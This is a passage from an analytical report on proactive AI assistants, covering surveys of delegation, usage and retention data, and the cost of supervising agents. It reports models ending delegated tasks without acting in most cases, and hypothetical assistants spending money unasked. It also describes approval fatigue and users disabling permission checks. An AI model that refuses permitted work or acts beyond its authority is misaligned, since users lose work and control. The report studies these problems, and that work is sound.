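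Many of the failures were failures to act. When users had delegated a task, the models ended without a valid attempt to carry it out in 77 percent of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 did so in 46 percent. Some of those cases may reflect clumsiness rather than caution. Still, if companies were training models to act as often as possible, the models would probably have made more errors by acting when they shouldn't. The test doesn't rule out commercial pressure in finished products, where companies add their own instructions and triggers.

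Models that did better work were only slightly better at choosing how far to go. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer, its work-quality score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its choice of how far to go stopped improving after a small increase in reasoning. This supports the earlier objection that skill at carrying out tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment about when to act. Dots and Duet launched with newer models, which may do better.

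The AI models that Oh and colleagues used as judges missed much of the problem. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5 for trustworthiness, even though it matched users' wishes poorly. A company that relies on AI judges to test its assistant could easily release one that people stop trusting.

### More output, less satisfaction

Two-thirds of the developers who completed Kuo and colleagues' study said the proactive suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27 percent considered them reliable. Both can be true because a few very useful suggestions can outweigh many poor ones.

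Suppose an assistant makes 12 suggestions in an hour. Two are useful and save the user five minutes each. The other ten are useless and take 30 seconds each to read and dismiss. The user finishes the hour five minutes ahead but has been annoyed ten times. A measure of output records the time saved but not the annoyance, which also affects the user's opinion of the assistant.

If each useless suggestion also loses the user another 30 seconds of concentration, the ten interruptions use up all ten of the minutes saved. In Horvitz's rule, B is still five minutes, but C rises from half a minute to one, which raises the threshold for stepping in from about 9 percent to about 17 percent. The assistant is right two times in twelve, also about 17 percent, so it was clearly worthwhile before and now barely breaks even. A company that counts only the time spent reading suggestions would not notice the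 change.

Users can lose trust in an assistant even when its average result is excellent, because trust depends on whether they can predict what it will do. If an assistant handles 19 errands perfectly and spends money without permission on the 20th, its user has a reason to watch all of the next 20. The assistant may have saved time overall, but the user now spends some of that time supervising it.

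### Imagined assistants and larger trials

People who used a proactive assistant were mostly more positive than people who imagined one. This may be partly because someone reading about an interruption can picture the annoyance but gets no finished work. The experiments in which people used an assistant may overstate how much people like them, because a 20-minute session is too short for the novelty to wear off and people who volunteer to test AI tools probably like them more than most.

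People can also be wrong about why they want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. Participants mostly chose the email that would take more effort to write. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important factor, though it had almost no relation to their choices. Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong, since participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency (the average ranks were 2.18 and 2.06). The finding is still a reason not to design an assistant entirely around what users say they want.

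Small samples make these results less certain. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 280 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Harari and Amir found for ChatGPT. Diebel and colleagues had about 46 in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. Studies of that size also tend to overestimate the significant effects they find.

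*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the largest experiment covered here, a four-week trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with 5,940 new customer service workers and about 2.56 million chats. One group had an extra box on the screen with AI suggestions that they could use, change or ignore, while the other group had no AI. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long trial in which 11 teaching assistants saw AI drafts of feedback for some students' work after grading it. Both trials compared showing AI suggestions unasked with showing none, so neither can separate the effect of having suggestions from the effect of showing them unasked.

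The Alibaba experiment could have separated the effect of the suggestions from the effect of offering them unasked by including a third group of workers who got the same suggestions only when they pressed a button. If this group had resolved as many chats and been happier, the unrequested suggestions would have been a nuisance. If they had rarely pressed the button and had resolved fewer chats, that would have been good evidence that people benefit from help they don't think to request.

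## Surveys of what people want assistants to do unasked

Since early 2025, pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people whether they would hand work to AI, but few of the questions concern unrequested help. Someone whose internet bill has gone up may want an assistant to find a cheaper deal, but not want it to start before they ask. They may also be unwilling to let it read their email and log in to their account, or to pay for the assistant. Surveys often combine these questions, although people answer them very differently.

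### Wanting help and wanting it unasked

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, conducted between January and May 2025. Each worker rated tasks from their own job. The researchers asked them to suppose an AI system could do the whole task, and then to answer "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks, even though workers had first considered whether they enjoyed the task and feared for their job. Most of this enthusiasm was mild, since only 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks averaged above 3.

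Shao and colleagues also asked workers "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to do each task effectively. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was a moderate amount, which the researchers call an equal partnership. For nearly half the tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. The researchers treat these answers as what workers want, but the question was about what the task needs, and a worker who wants to be rid of a task may still doubt that AI can do it alone.

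Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters would let AI help at least a little with day-to-day activities, and about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Neither question covers who should start the work. People can want both help and control, and an assistant that waits for requests would give them both.

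*The New AI Handshake* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which the trade publisher PYMNTS asked consumers directly about initiative. Of those surveyed, 41 percent preferred "AI you go to", which they activate themselves, 36 percent preferred "AI that comes to you", which brings up information automatically, and 23 percent had no preference. In terms of intervention depth, the 36 percent chose only suggestions, and PYMNTS did not ask about unrequested actions.

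Among those who preferred to go to the AI, 74.1 percent wanted to control when it was involved, and 56.1 percent didn't want it monitoring their activity or data. Only 20 percent, or about 8 percent of everyone surveyed, doubted that it would get things right, so more accurate models would remove an objection that few of these people raised. Monitoring is also hard to avoid, because an assistant that looks for useful work has to keep reading the inbox, while one that books a flight on request needs access to only that trip.

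### Approval, access and money

Most pollsters have asked instead whether people would let AI act without approval, which concerns autonomy. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reported an October 2026 survey of 1,442 Australians by the market research firm Conjointly. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first. Conjointly asked 1,385 US adults the same questions, and the figure was 40 percent.

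| Task done without checking first | Australians who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Make a restaurant reservation | 17% |
| Book flights or holidays | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |

A company that turned on any one of these for everyone would go against the stated wishes of about three-quarters or more of Australians. In December 2025, YouGov found that 72 percent of British adults would never trust AI to act on their behalf without approval for each action.

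These refusals count less against the assistants of late 2026 than they seem to, because Muse and Duet mostly make a suggestion and wait. Someone who insists on approving every action might still welcome an unrequested warning about a bill.

Surveys mostly show that people accept AI in low-stakes tasks and refuse it in high-stakes ones, but negotiation is an exception. When YouGov asked 1,126 US citizens in June 2026 what they would let AI do without human oversight, 28 percent chose negotiating the price of a major purchase, which was one of the two most popular tasks, along with answering their calls and messages. In a global survey, EY (2026) found that 36 percent would prefer AI to apply discounts at checkout automatically. People may care less about the sum involved than about whether the AI can leave them worse off. A failed negotiation leaves the old price in place (a small C in Horvitz's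 rule), while a mistaken purchase takes money out of their account (a large C).

Many people are also reluctant to give an agent access to their details, even for a purchase they requested. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, in which half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details to complete a purchase they had asked for. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) reports that 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but fewer than 40 percent would give it access to their saved details.

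Neither PYMNTS nor Conjointly reported how much people would pay for an assistant that acts unasked. A pollster could test this by offering two versions of an assistant, with only the more expensive one looking for work on its own. In the earlier cost example, checking an inbox every half hour cost about $10 a month even on a cheaper model. If people who like unrequested help would pay only $3 more for it, merchants, advertisers or investors would have to cover the rest, and their interests would influence what the assistant does.

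### Age and experience

Younger adults are more open to unrequested help. PYMNTS found that 48 percent of Gen Z preferred AI that comes to them, compared with 21 percent of baby boomers and older people. In Conjointly's Australian survey, 38 percent of people under 30 would consider using a personal agent, compared with 12 percent of those over 55. The pattern is less consistent for payments. In SEON's survey, 47 percent of Gen Z were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 34 percent of millennials.

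People can want AI to handle tasks for them and still think it is bad for the world. In 2026, Gallup found that 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that adults under 30 used AI more than older people but were also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves.

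How much people already use AI matters even more than age. In PYMNTS's survey, 55 percent of the heaviest users preferred AI that comes to them, compared with 18 percent of light users. YouGov found that 52 percent of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase unsupervised, compared with 8 percent of those who never used it.

Experience may change people's views, as PYMNTS concludes, but people who like AI also use it more, and a survey taken once cannot separate the two effects. The trend over time does not support PYMNTS's conclusion. *The AI-Powered Consumer*, a five-country survey by the consultancy Prophet, reports that use of generative AI rose from 45 percent of consumers in 2024 to about 73 percent in early 2026, while excitement about it fell by about 7 percent. However, the newest users were probably less keen to begin with, which would lower the average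 even if nobody had changed their mind.

These comparisons are all between people who use AI more and people who use it less, mainly as a chatbot. Very few respondents can have used an assistant that starts work on its own. In EY's survey, 16 percent said that in the previous six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. SEON reported that 68 percent of US adults use an AI agent every week, which is hard to believe, since only 49 percent told Pew in February that they ever used a chatbot. Many of SEON's respondents presumably counted chatbots as agents.

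Respondents' inexperience with proactive assistants could bias their answers in either direction. In the experiments, people who used a proactive assistant mostly liked it better than people who imagined one, so surveys may understate demand. But respondents also don't have to read unwanted notifications or undo an assistant's mistakes, which would lead them to overstate it.

### From 7 percent to 69 percent

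Estimates of how many people would let AI buy things for them vary by a factor of ten. The lowest is from Conjointly, and the highest is from the marketing agency Croud, as reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026). The estimates in between are from the research firm Gartner (2026), the consultancy Accenture (reported in Chain Store Age), the marketing software company Omnisend (reported in TechRadar's *Consumers are warming up to AI assistants, survey finds*), and YouGov.

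| Pollster | People asked | What they would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjointly | 1,442 Australians, October 2026 | An agent making a purchase without checking first | 7% |
| Accenture | Over 25,000 people in 16 countries, 2026 | An agent shopping autonomously and completing purchases | 9% |
| Gartner | 322 Americans, January 2026 | AI making purchase decisions in low-stakes categories | 11% at most |
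| Omnisend | 1,026 Americans, early 2025 | AI tools making purchases for them | 34% |
| YouGov | 1,000 Americans | AI making purchases for them ("very or somewhat likely") | 42% |
| Croud | Americans, August 2026 | AI buying something without approval for that transaction | 69% |

Much of the difference comes from whether the question rules out approval. Omnisend's and YouGov's figures, as reported, don't exclude it, so they may include people who expect to confirm each purchase. In another survey, YouGov found that 56 percent of Americans would not let AI shop for them at all and 24 percent would insist on approving every transaction, leaving at most 20 percent who would accept less oversight. The last two groups total at most 44 percent, close to YouGov's other figure of 42 percent. More than half of the people willing to let AI shop therefore want to approve each purchase.

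Croud's figure counts anyone who would let AI buy something, even a small item such as washing-up liquid. But differences in wording and nationality probably can't explain the 62-point gap between Croud's and Conjointly's figures, and the two firms may have recruited very different people.

Safeguards also change people's answers. In a survey described by Retail Dive, 42 percent of US millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the purchase within seven days. About a third would without the right to return it. A refund makes a mistake cheaper, so these respondents adjusted their threshold for letting the agent act much as Horvitz's rule recommends.

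Companies with something to sell tend to publish results from the more flattering questions. The 9 percent in the table comes from Accenture's survey, but TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* led with a different result from the same survey, that 74 percent would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. People who would trust neither with their bank card could still say they trust the agent more. Adobe, which sells marketing software, reports that 83 percent of consumers would trust a specialised agent with specific financial tasks without human oversight. Respondents who read "specialised" and "specific" could picture something trivial and well tested. In YouGov's British survey, 64 percent would never trust AI to make financial decisions.

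Prophet found that two-thirds of consumers want AI to anticipate their needs unasked, but it interviewed only people who had used AI in the previous six months. If two-thirds of the 49 percent of Americans who use chatbots wanted this and no one else did, about a third of all adults would want it, close to PYMNTS's 36 percent. Prophet also has a commercial incentive to report such demand, because it offers to help businesses prepare for a world without prompts. SEON has the opposite incentive, because it sells fraud prevention and benefits when people worry about fraud.

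Independent pollsters can disagree just as widely. In YouGov's June survey, 25 percent of Americans said they would definitely or probably let AI decide whether they got a mortgage or loan without human oversight. Weeks later, a team led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults. Its report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans. The Rutgers survey also offered the option of AI that assists without deciding, which presumably drew some people who would otherwise have said "probably".

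### Before and after the launches

If companies built proactive assistants because users wanted them, users should have expressed that demand first. Before Pulse launched in September 2025, the Stanford, Pew and Omnisend surveys had shown that many people wanted AI to do things for them, but none had established that people wanted it to act without being asked. PYMNTS asked that question six months after Pulse launched, but before Muse, dots and Duet.

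In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 29 percent of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 named chatbots as the first type of AI they thought of, and fewer than 0.5 percent named agents. This is weak evidence against the demand explanation, because people seldom ask for a kind of product they have never seen. But it does make it unlikely that the large companies were responding to strong public demand.

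Shao and colleagues tested more directly whether start-ups build the automation workers want. They matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey. Tasks that workers had little desire to automate had about as many companies each as tasks they strongly wanted automated. The matching is approximate because a language model did it from short company descriptions. Start-ups also sell mainly to employers, who may want a task automated when the person doing it does not.

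Willingness to delegate looks about the same before and after the launches. It was 34 percent in Omnisend's survey in early 2025. In October 2025, about 30 percent of US adults would let an assistant manage certain personal tasks independently, according to PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants*. A year later, with Muse and dots on sale, 32 percent of Conjointly's American respondents would consider using a personal agent. The questions differ too much to rule out a change, but the results show no surge in demand that companies might have followed or that their marketing might have created.

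A third of US adults is still more than 80 million people, enough for a profitable product. What people say they want can therefore explain why companies offered proactive assistants to those who signed up for them. It is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI made dots the default for Enterprise customers, since an employer's staff will include many people who would rather an assistant waited to be asked.

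## How people use proactive assistants once they have them

By mid-October 2026, Americans had downloaded Meta's Muse about 10 million times, equivalent to roughly 4 percent of the adult population. That is a lot for six weeks, but a download doesn't show that Muse was useful to the person who installed it, let alone that they wanted it to act without being asked.

Most of the published data on the new assistants is about Muse. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how many people use dots or Duet.

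### Muse's first six weeks

By 22 September, two weeks after its launch, Muse had passed ChatGPT to top Apple's chart of free apps (Revell, 2026, *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*). The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had been downloaded 10.2 million times in the United States, and found that only 11 other apps had reached 10 million American downloads within 40 days (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*). Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped*).

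ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million American downloads in its first 40 days, Grok's had 500,000 and Claude's 200,000, according to 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), a Japanese report on the same estimates. The comparison overstates Muse's lead, because ChatGPT had been available on the web for months before it had an app. Meta also promoted Muse heavily, devoting an estimated 39 percent of its US advertising spending to the app in the first part of October, up from 23 percent in September. The last app to reach 10 million downloads so quickly was Meta's Threads, in 2023. Muse's downloads may therefore reflect Meta's reach as much as demand for proactive assistants.

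A chart position is even weaker evidence of use. Apple's chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so an app can stay at the top even if the people who installed it a month ago have stopped opening it. This is how Muse could still lead the chart six weeks after launch even though, in Siegler's view, most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with" AI assistants. Siegler thinks many people start with one idea for using an assistant, perhaps from a friend, and that once they have tried it, the assistant is little more than a demo to them.

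Counts of active users come closer to measuring use, but new users inflate them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, reported these figures on 1 October, 23 days after the launch. Weekly users therefore equaled about 60 percent of downloads, but they included anyone who installed Muse that week and opened it once. If downloads had come at a steady rate, about 1.5 million would have been in the final week. Counting all of those people as weekly users leaves 1.5 million active users among the 3.5 million who had installed Muse earlier, or 43 percent. The true share was probably lower, since downloads were speeding up.

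Retention, the share of new users who are still using an app after a given time, avoids this problem.

| | After 7 days | After 14 days | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 30% | 23% | 77% |
| Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | 19% | 16% | 84% |

Muse kept more of its new users than the chatbots did, which is the best evidence so far that people found it worth returning to. But its lead shrank from 11 points to 7 in a week, and two measurements are too few to tell whether Muse will keep more users in the long run or just loses them more slowly.

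### Opens, minutes and saved time

Suppose an assistant finds an electricity bill in its user's inbox and sends a message saying that payment is due tomorrow. The user opens the app, wonders whether the automatic payment has failed, checks with the bank and finds that everything is in order. This takes the user two minutes, and the company counts one more daily active user. If the assistant sends the same message to a million people and a fifth of them react this way, the company records 200,000 extra opens and its users lose more than 6,600 hours. An assistant that detected the automatic payment and sent no message would have served them better, but its usage figures would have been lower.

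Notifications can affect retention in the same way. If Muse had been no more appealing than the three chatbots, 19 percent of new users would have come back on the seventh day anyway. A notification that day would have had to bring back about one in seven of the remaining 81 percent to raise the figure to 30 percent. That seems achievable for an app people installed a week ago. The calculation shows that notifications could have produced Muse's lead, but not that they did.

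Siegler thinks people need such prompts to get started, and sees the same messages as a benefit to users. Siegler is impressed by messages such as reminders of deadlines mentioned in emails, and older emails that answer a question in a current thread. A user who returns to Muse because of one of these has gained something. But Siegler also warns that people will turn an assistant off if it sends too many messages or seems to know too much. Poor notifications could therefore raise use in the first two weeks and lower it over the following months, which the published retention figures don't cover.

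Time spent in an app is harder still to interpret. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of American daily chatbot users who used Meta AI, Meta's ordinary chatbot, rose from 15 percent in June to 18 percent in July. Its users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in it, compared with 22 minutes for ChatGPT's users. Short visits might be a bad sign for a chatbot that people use for company or study, but they could mean that an assistant that runs errands finished the job quickly.

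Companies nevertheless had a growing reason to care about repeat visits. Apptopia found in its September edition that yearly growth in daily users of chatbot apps had slowed in every month of 2026. When fewer new users arrive, a company gains relatively more by bringing back existing users, and an assistant that messages them first is one way to do that. The timing fits the commercial explanation, but it isn't evidence that any company launched an assistant for this reason.

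A feature's position in an app also affects how many people use it. In December 2026, OpenAI introduced a layout that puts dots in a bar at the bottom of the mobile app for every Plus and Pro subscriber. Ortiz found dots by tapping their tab at random, so a more prominent tab will probably lead more people to create a dot. Some of them will be glad they did, but the total will also include dots created by people who aren't. The Enterprise default will likewise inflate any count of workplaces that have dots.

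| Measure | What it can show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and chart position | Curiosity | Advertising and a free price |
| Daily or weekly users | How many people open the app | New arrivals, notifications and prominent buttons |
| Retention | Whether people come back | Notifications, and the trouble of instructing a new assistant |
| Time spent | How much attention the app takes | Slow errands raise it and quick ones lower it |
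| Notifications switched off | Annoyance strong enough to act on | Settings that are hard to find |
| Refunds and reversed actions | Mistakes that users notice | Refunds that are hard to get |

The last two figures would be the most useful for judging unrequested help, because they record users making an effort to undo something the assistant did. Companies also have the least reason to publish them, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have released them for Muse, dots or Duet.

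### What people ask for when they start the work

Much larger datasets cover assistants that wait for a request. They show whether people were already using AI for the tasks that proactive assistants now do, but they can't show whether people like unrequested help.

In 2025 OpenAI sorted a sample of messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts into three categories. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49 percent were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40 percent were "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task) and 11 percent were "expressing" (neither). Asking had grown faster than doing and reached 52 percent by the middle of the year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). But doing made up 56 percent of work messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal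 About ChatGPT Use*.

In the year before Pulse, people increasingly used ChatGPT for advice, which doesn't suggest that user demand was leading OpenAI to build agents. But ChatGPT could do very little on other websites until ChatGPT agent arrived that July.

A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) described a technology "moving beyond answers and into action". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. This compares two settings, so it doesn't show a change over time. Outside work, where personal assistants are supposed to help most, asking was still the largest category.

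Even a clear rise in doing would not show whether assistants are taking more initiative, because OpenAI classifies the messages that users send. If a dot texts its owner about a cheaper television and the owner replies "yes, claim the refund", that reply would presumably count as doing, just as if the owner had thought of it. Suggestions that the owner ignores don't appear in the data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series to September 2026, also leaves out Enterprise accounts and Codex, so it probably understates technical and business work.

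OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks is cumulative, so it can only go up, but the rise in messages suggests that many people find new uses for a chatbot that mostly responds only when asked, without the prompting Siegler says they need. However, OpenAI excluded anyone who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account, and those people are the most likely to have had no idea what to ask.

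*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use the agent built into Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. The agent sends emails, books flights and makes purchases when a user tells it to. The researchers, most of whom worked for Perplexity, classified every request that 100,000 users made to the agent between July and October 2025. Productivity accounted for 36 percent of requests, learning for 21, media for 16 and shopping for 10. The most common single task was help with exercises, at 9 percent.

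The demand explanation in the first section's table predicted that launches would follow heavy use of manual versions. People did use Comet's agent, but the six most common kinds of work were courses, shopping for goods, research, document editing, account management and social media. Email and calendar management, the core of Google's CC and Anthropic's Duet, were not among them. This is some evidence against the demand explanation, but a browser is an awkward place to manage email, and people can't ask for a reminder about a bill they have forgotten.

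Early users were also unusually active. People who got Comet on its first day made nine times as many agent requests, on average, as those who joined when it opened to everyone on 2 October. Most of that gap may be because the first group had 15 weeks to make requests and the last group had three. Per day, the first group made less than twice as many. But it was made up of subscribers paying $200 a month and people picked from a waitlist, who were presumably keener than most. Everything published about Muse so far is also about its earliest users.

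### Delegating a task and working through it together

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, distinguishes between handing a task over and collaborating on it. Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, even though its models improved over that period. People who wanted to hand over whole jobs may have moved to other products, such as the coding agent Claude Code, making the remaining chat use more collaborative.

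The June edition supports that possibility. When people produce a blog post in the ordinary chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session for the same task contains one human prompt. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that all used Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the choice of product probably matters more than the choice of model.

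People delegated different amounts to equally able models, which is a problem for the simplest form of the capability explanation. Product design may explain the difference, in which case companies have considerable influence over how much users delegate. But users choose their product, and someone who already wants to delegate a job will open Claude Code. Either way, the evidence concerns how autonomously assistants work once prompted, because a person still typed the prompt that began each median session.

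### Where use and survey answers disagree

The widest gap is between interest and lasting use. About a third of American adults told Conjointly that they would consider a personal agent. If 23 percent of Muse's 10.2 million downloads led to someone still using it two weeks later, that is 2.3 million people, or just under 1 percent of adults. This figure leaves out people who use Muse through WhatsApp without installing the app, and it will probably rise, since six weeks is early. For now, survey answers look like a poor guide to how many people will keep using an assistant.

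People may also be less cautious in practice than in surveys. Half of the Americans in SEON's survey were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested, yet purchases through Muse averaged more than $200. But the buyers could have come from the other half, and Meta hasn't said what share of users bought anything. Muse also asks for approval before each purchase, so its sales don't contradict the finding that only 7 percent of Australians would let an agent buy without checking first.

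Workers told the Stanford researchers that many tasks needed an equal partnership with AI. Producing a blog post over 13 rounds of conversation fits that answer, but giving Claude Code a single prompt doesn't. Programmers use Claude Code heavily and may be unusually willing to delegate.

Anthropic has linked what people say about AI to how they use it, by matching about 9,700 survey responses with a sample of each respondent's sessions, using methods designed to protect privacy. More than half of respondents hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to take over tedious tasks. A company that sells a proactive assistant could likewise ask people whether they want unrequested help, then check whether those who said no had turned it off.

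### A trial that would separate the explanations

Meta could learn much more from a trial that randomly assigned new Muse users to one of two versions, with the same model and the same access to email, calendars and shops. One version would look for work and send suggestions, as Muse does now, while the other would do nothing until its user made a request. Equal access is essential, and the programming experiment by Chen and colleagues lacked it.

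The trial would need very few of Muse's users. For a difference of d between two groups, when a share p of people stay, a common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d².

With 23 percent of users staying for two weeks, detecting a difference of one percentage point in that share takes about 28,000 people per group. The two groups together would be roughly 0.6 percent of Muse's accounts.

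Meta would have to publish satisfaction alongside retention, and survey both the people who left and those who stayed. It should also run the trial for at least three months, so annoyance has time to build up. Counting how often people open the assistant would favour the proactive version, because its notifications prompt some of those opens, but counting only requests would favour the reactive version, since a good proactive assistant makes some requests unnecessary. A fairer final measure would be which version people choose after everyone has tried both, with neither selected in advance.

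If the proactive version raised both retention and satisfaction, and most people chose it, that would be strong evidence for the demand explanation. If it raised retention while satisfaction stayed flat or fell, notifications would be bringing people back without making them better off. Companies with large consumer apps routinely test features on random groups of users, so Meta and OpenAI may already know which result is more accurate. A company that saw the second result and left the notifications on would be responding to commercial pressure.

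## What it costs to supervise an assistant that acts unasked

People spend time checking help they didn't request, and retention figures and satisfaction surveys can easily miss that time. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester of dots who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Checking the amount and the address takes the same effort whoever thought of the invoice. But the tester also had to make sure that he hadn't already billed the publication and that he wanted to charge for the piece, which he would presumably have settled before asking for an invoice himself.

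Suppose an assistant carries out 95 percent of its tasks correctly. If it works only on request, its user should reject 5 results in 100. If it also chooses the tasks, and one in five of its choices is unwanted, only 76 percent of its actions are both wanted and done correctly (0.95 × 0.80), so the user should reject 24 in 100. The additional mistakes are also harder to spot because the task itself may be done correctly, as when the assistant cancels a subscription its user wanted to keep.

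### Forty actions a day

A hypothetical assistant proposes 40 actions a day, of which 1 percent are harmful. The table compares a user who reads each proposal with one who approves them out of habit. All the figures are invented.

| | Careful review | Habitual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time per day | About 13 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Harmful actions caught | 70% | 10% |
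| A harmful action gets through | About every 8 days | About every 3 days |

Careful review takes 12 more minutes a day and stops an extra 0.24 harmful actions, which works out to 50 minutes for each extra one stopped. If a typical mistake takes 12 minutes to undo, the user is right to approve proposals without careful review. But 50 minutes is well worth spending to stop the assistant from sending a client's contract to a competitor. The user can't tell how serious a mistake would be without reading the proposal.

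Careful review is even less attractive with better models. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, each additional harmful action that careful review stops takes more than eight hours of reading. Habitual approval lets a harmful action through about every 28 days, which is safer than careful review of the weaker assistant. People who stop reading as their assistant improves may therefore be choosing sensibly, though this leaves them exposed to the rare mistake that does great damage.

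If each action saves a minute, the careful user gains 40 minutes a day and spends 13 of them on review. That user still saves time overall unless the average missed mistake wastes more than about 3 hours and 40 minutes. For the habitual approver, the limit is about 1 hour and 45 minutes. Review and missed mistakes can thus take up a large share of the time saved without using up all of it, so they don't refute the demand explanation for errands whose mistakes are easy to fix.

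### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The problem is older than AI agents. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which people clicked through 70.2 percent of one kind of security warning in Chrome.

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask permission before running many commands. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Amazon found almost the same rate, 97.1 percent, in a week of sessions with its coding agent Kiro (Giri and Raina, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, 2026). High approval rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because even a perfect reviewer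 would approve 99 percent of the actions in the example above.

Anthropic also tested attention directly. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

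The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful on real projects. The testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because it was the same at the start and at the end. Still, 40 requests spread over a day may tire people less than 50 in one sitting.

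People do push back when asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections presumably concern taste or scope rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. An assistant switching its user's internet provider could present the whole plan once, including when it will cancel the old contract, instead of asking permission at each of ten steps.

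Frequent requests also lead people to turn the protection off. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's early 2026 study of this. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic interprets the rise as trust growing steadily. It adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked, and people who distrust the product are also less likely to reach 750 sessions. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. In Kiro, 13.4 percent of sessions started with all approvals off.

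If a company sets its assistant to ask before every action, some users may therefore approve requests without reading them and others may turn the checks off, which leaves both groups with less protection than the setting appears to provide.

### Fewer and better questions

A company could instead limit how often its assistant may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested interruption budgets, which cap the number of optional questions an agent can ask its user during a task. After reaching the cap, the agent has to carry on without asking. The researchers tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with another model playing the customer and revealing details only when asked. Without a cap, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

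Zhang and colleagues also measured how demanding each question was. One agent might ask a customer to confirm the only order they have, while another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. A simple count treats these as equal. The researchers instead gave each question a cost of

1 + e + w,

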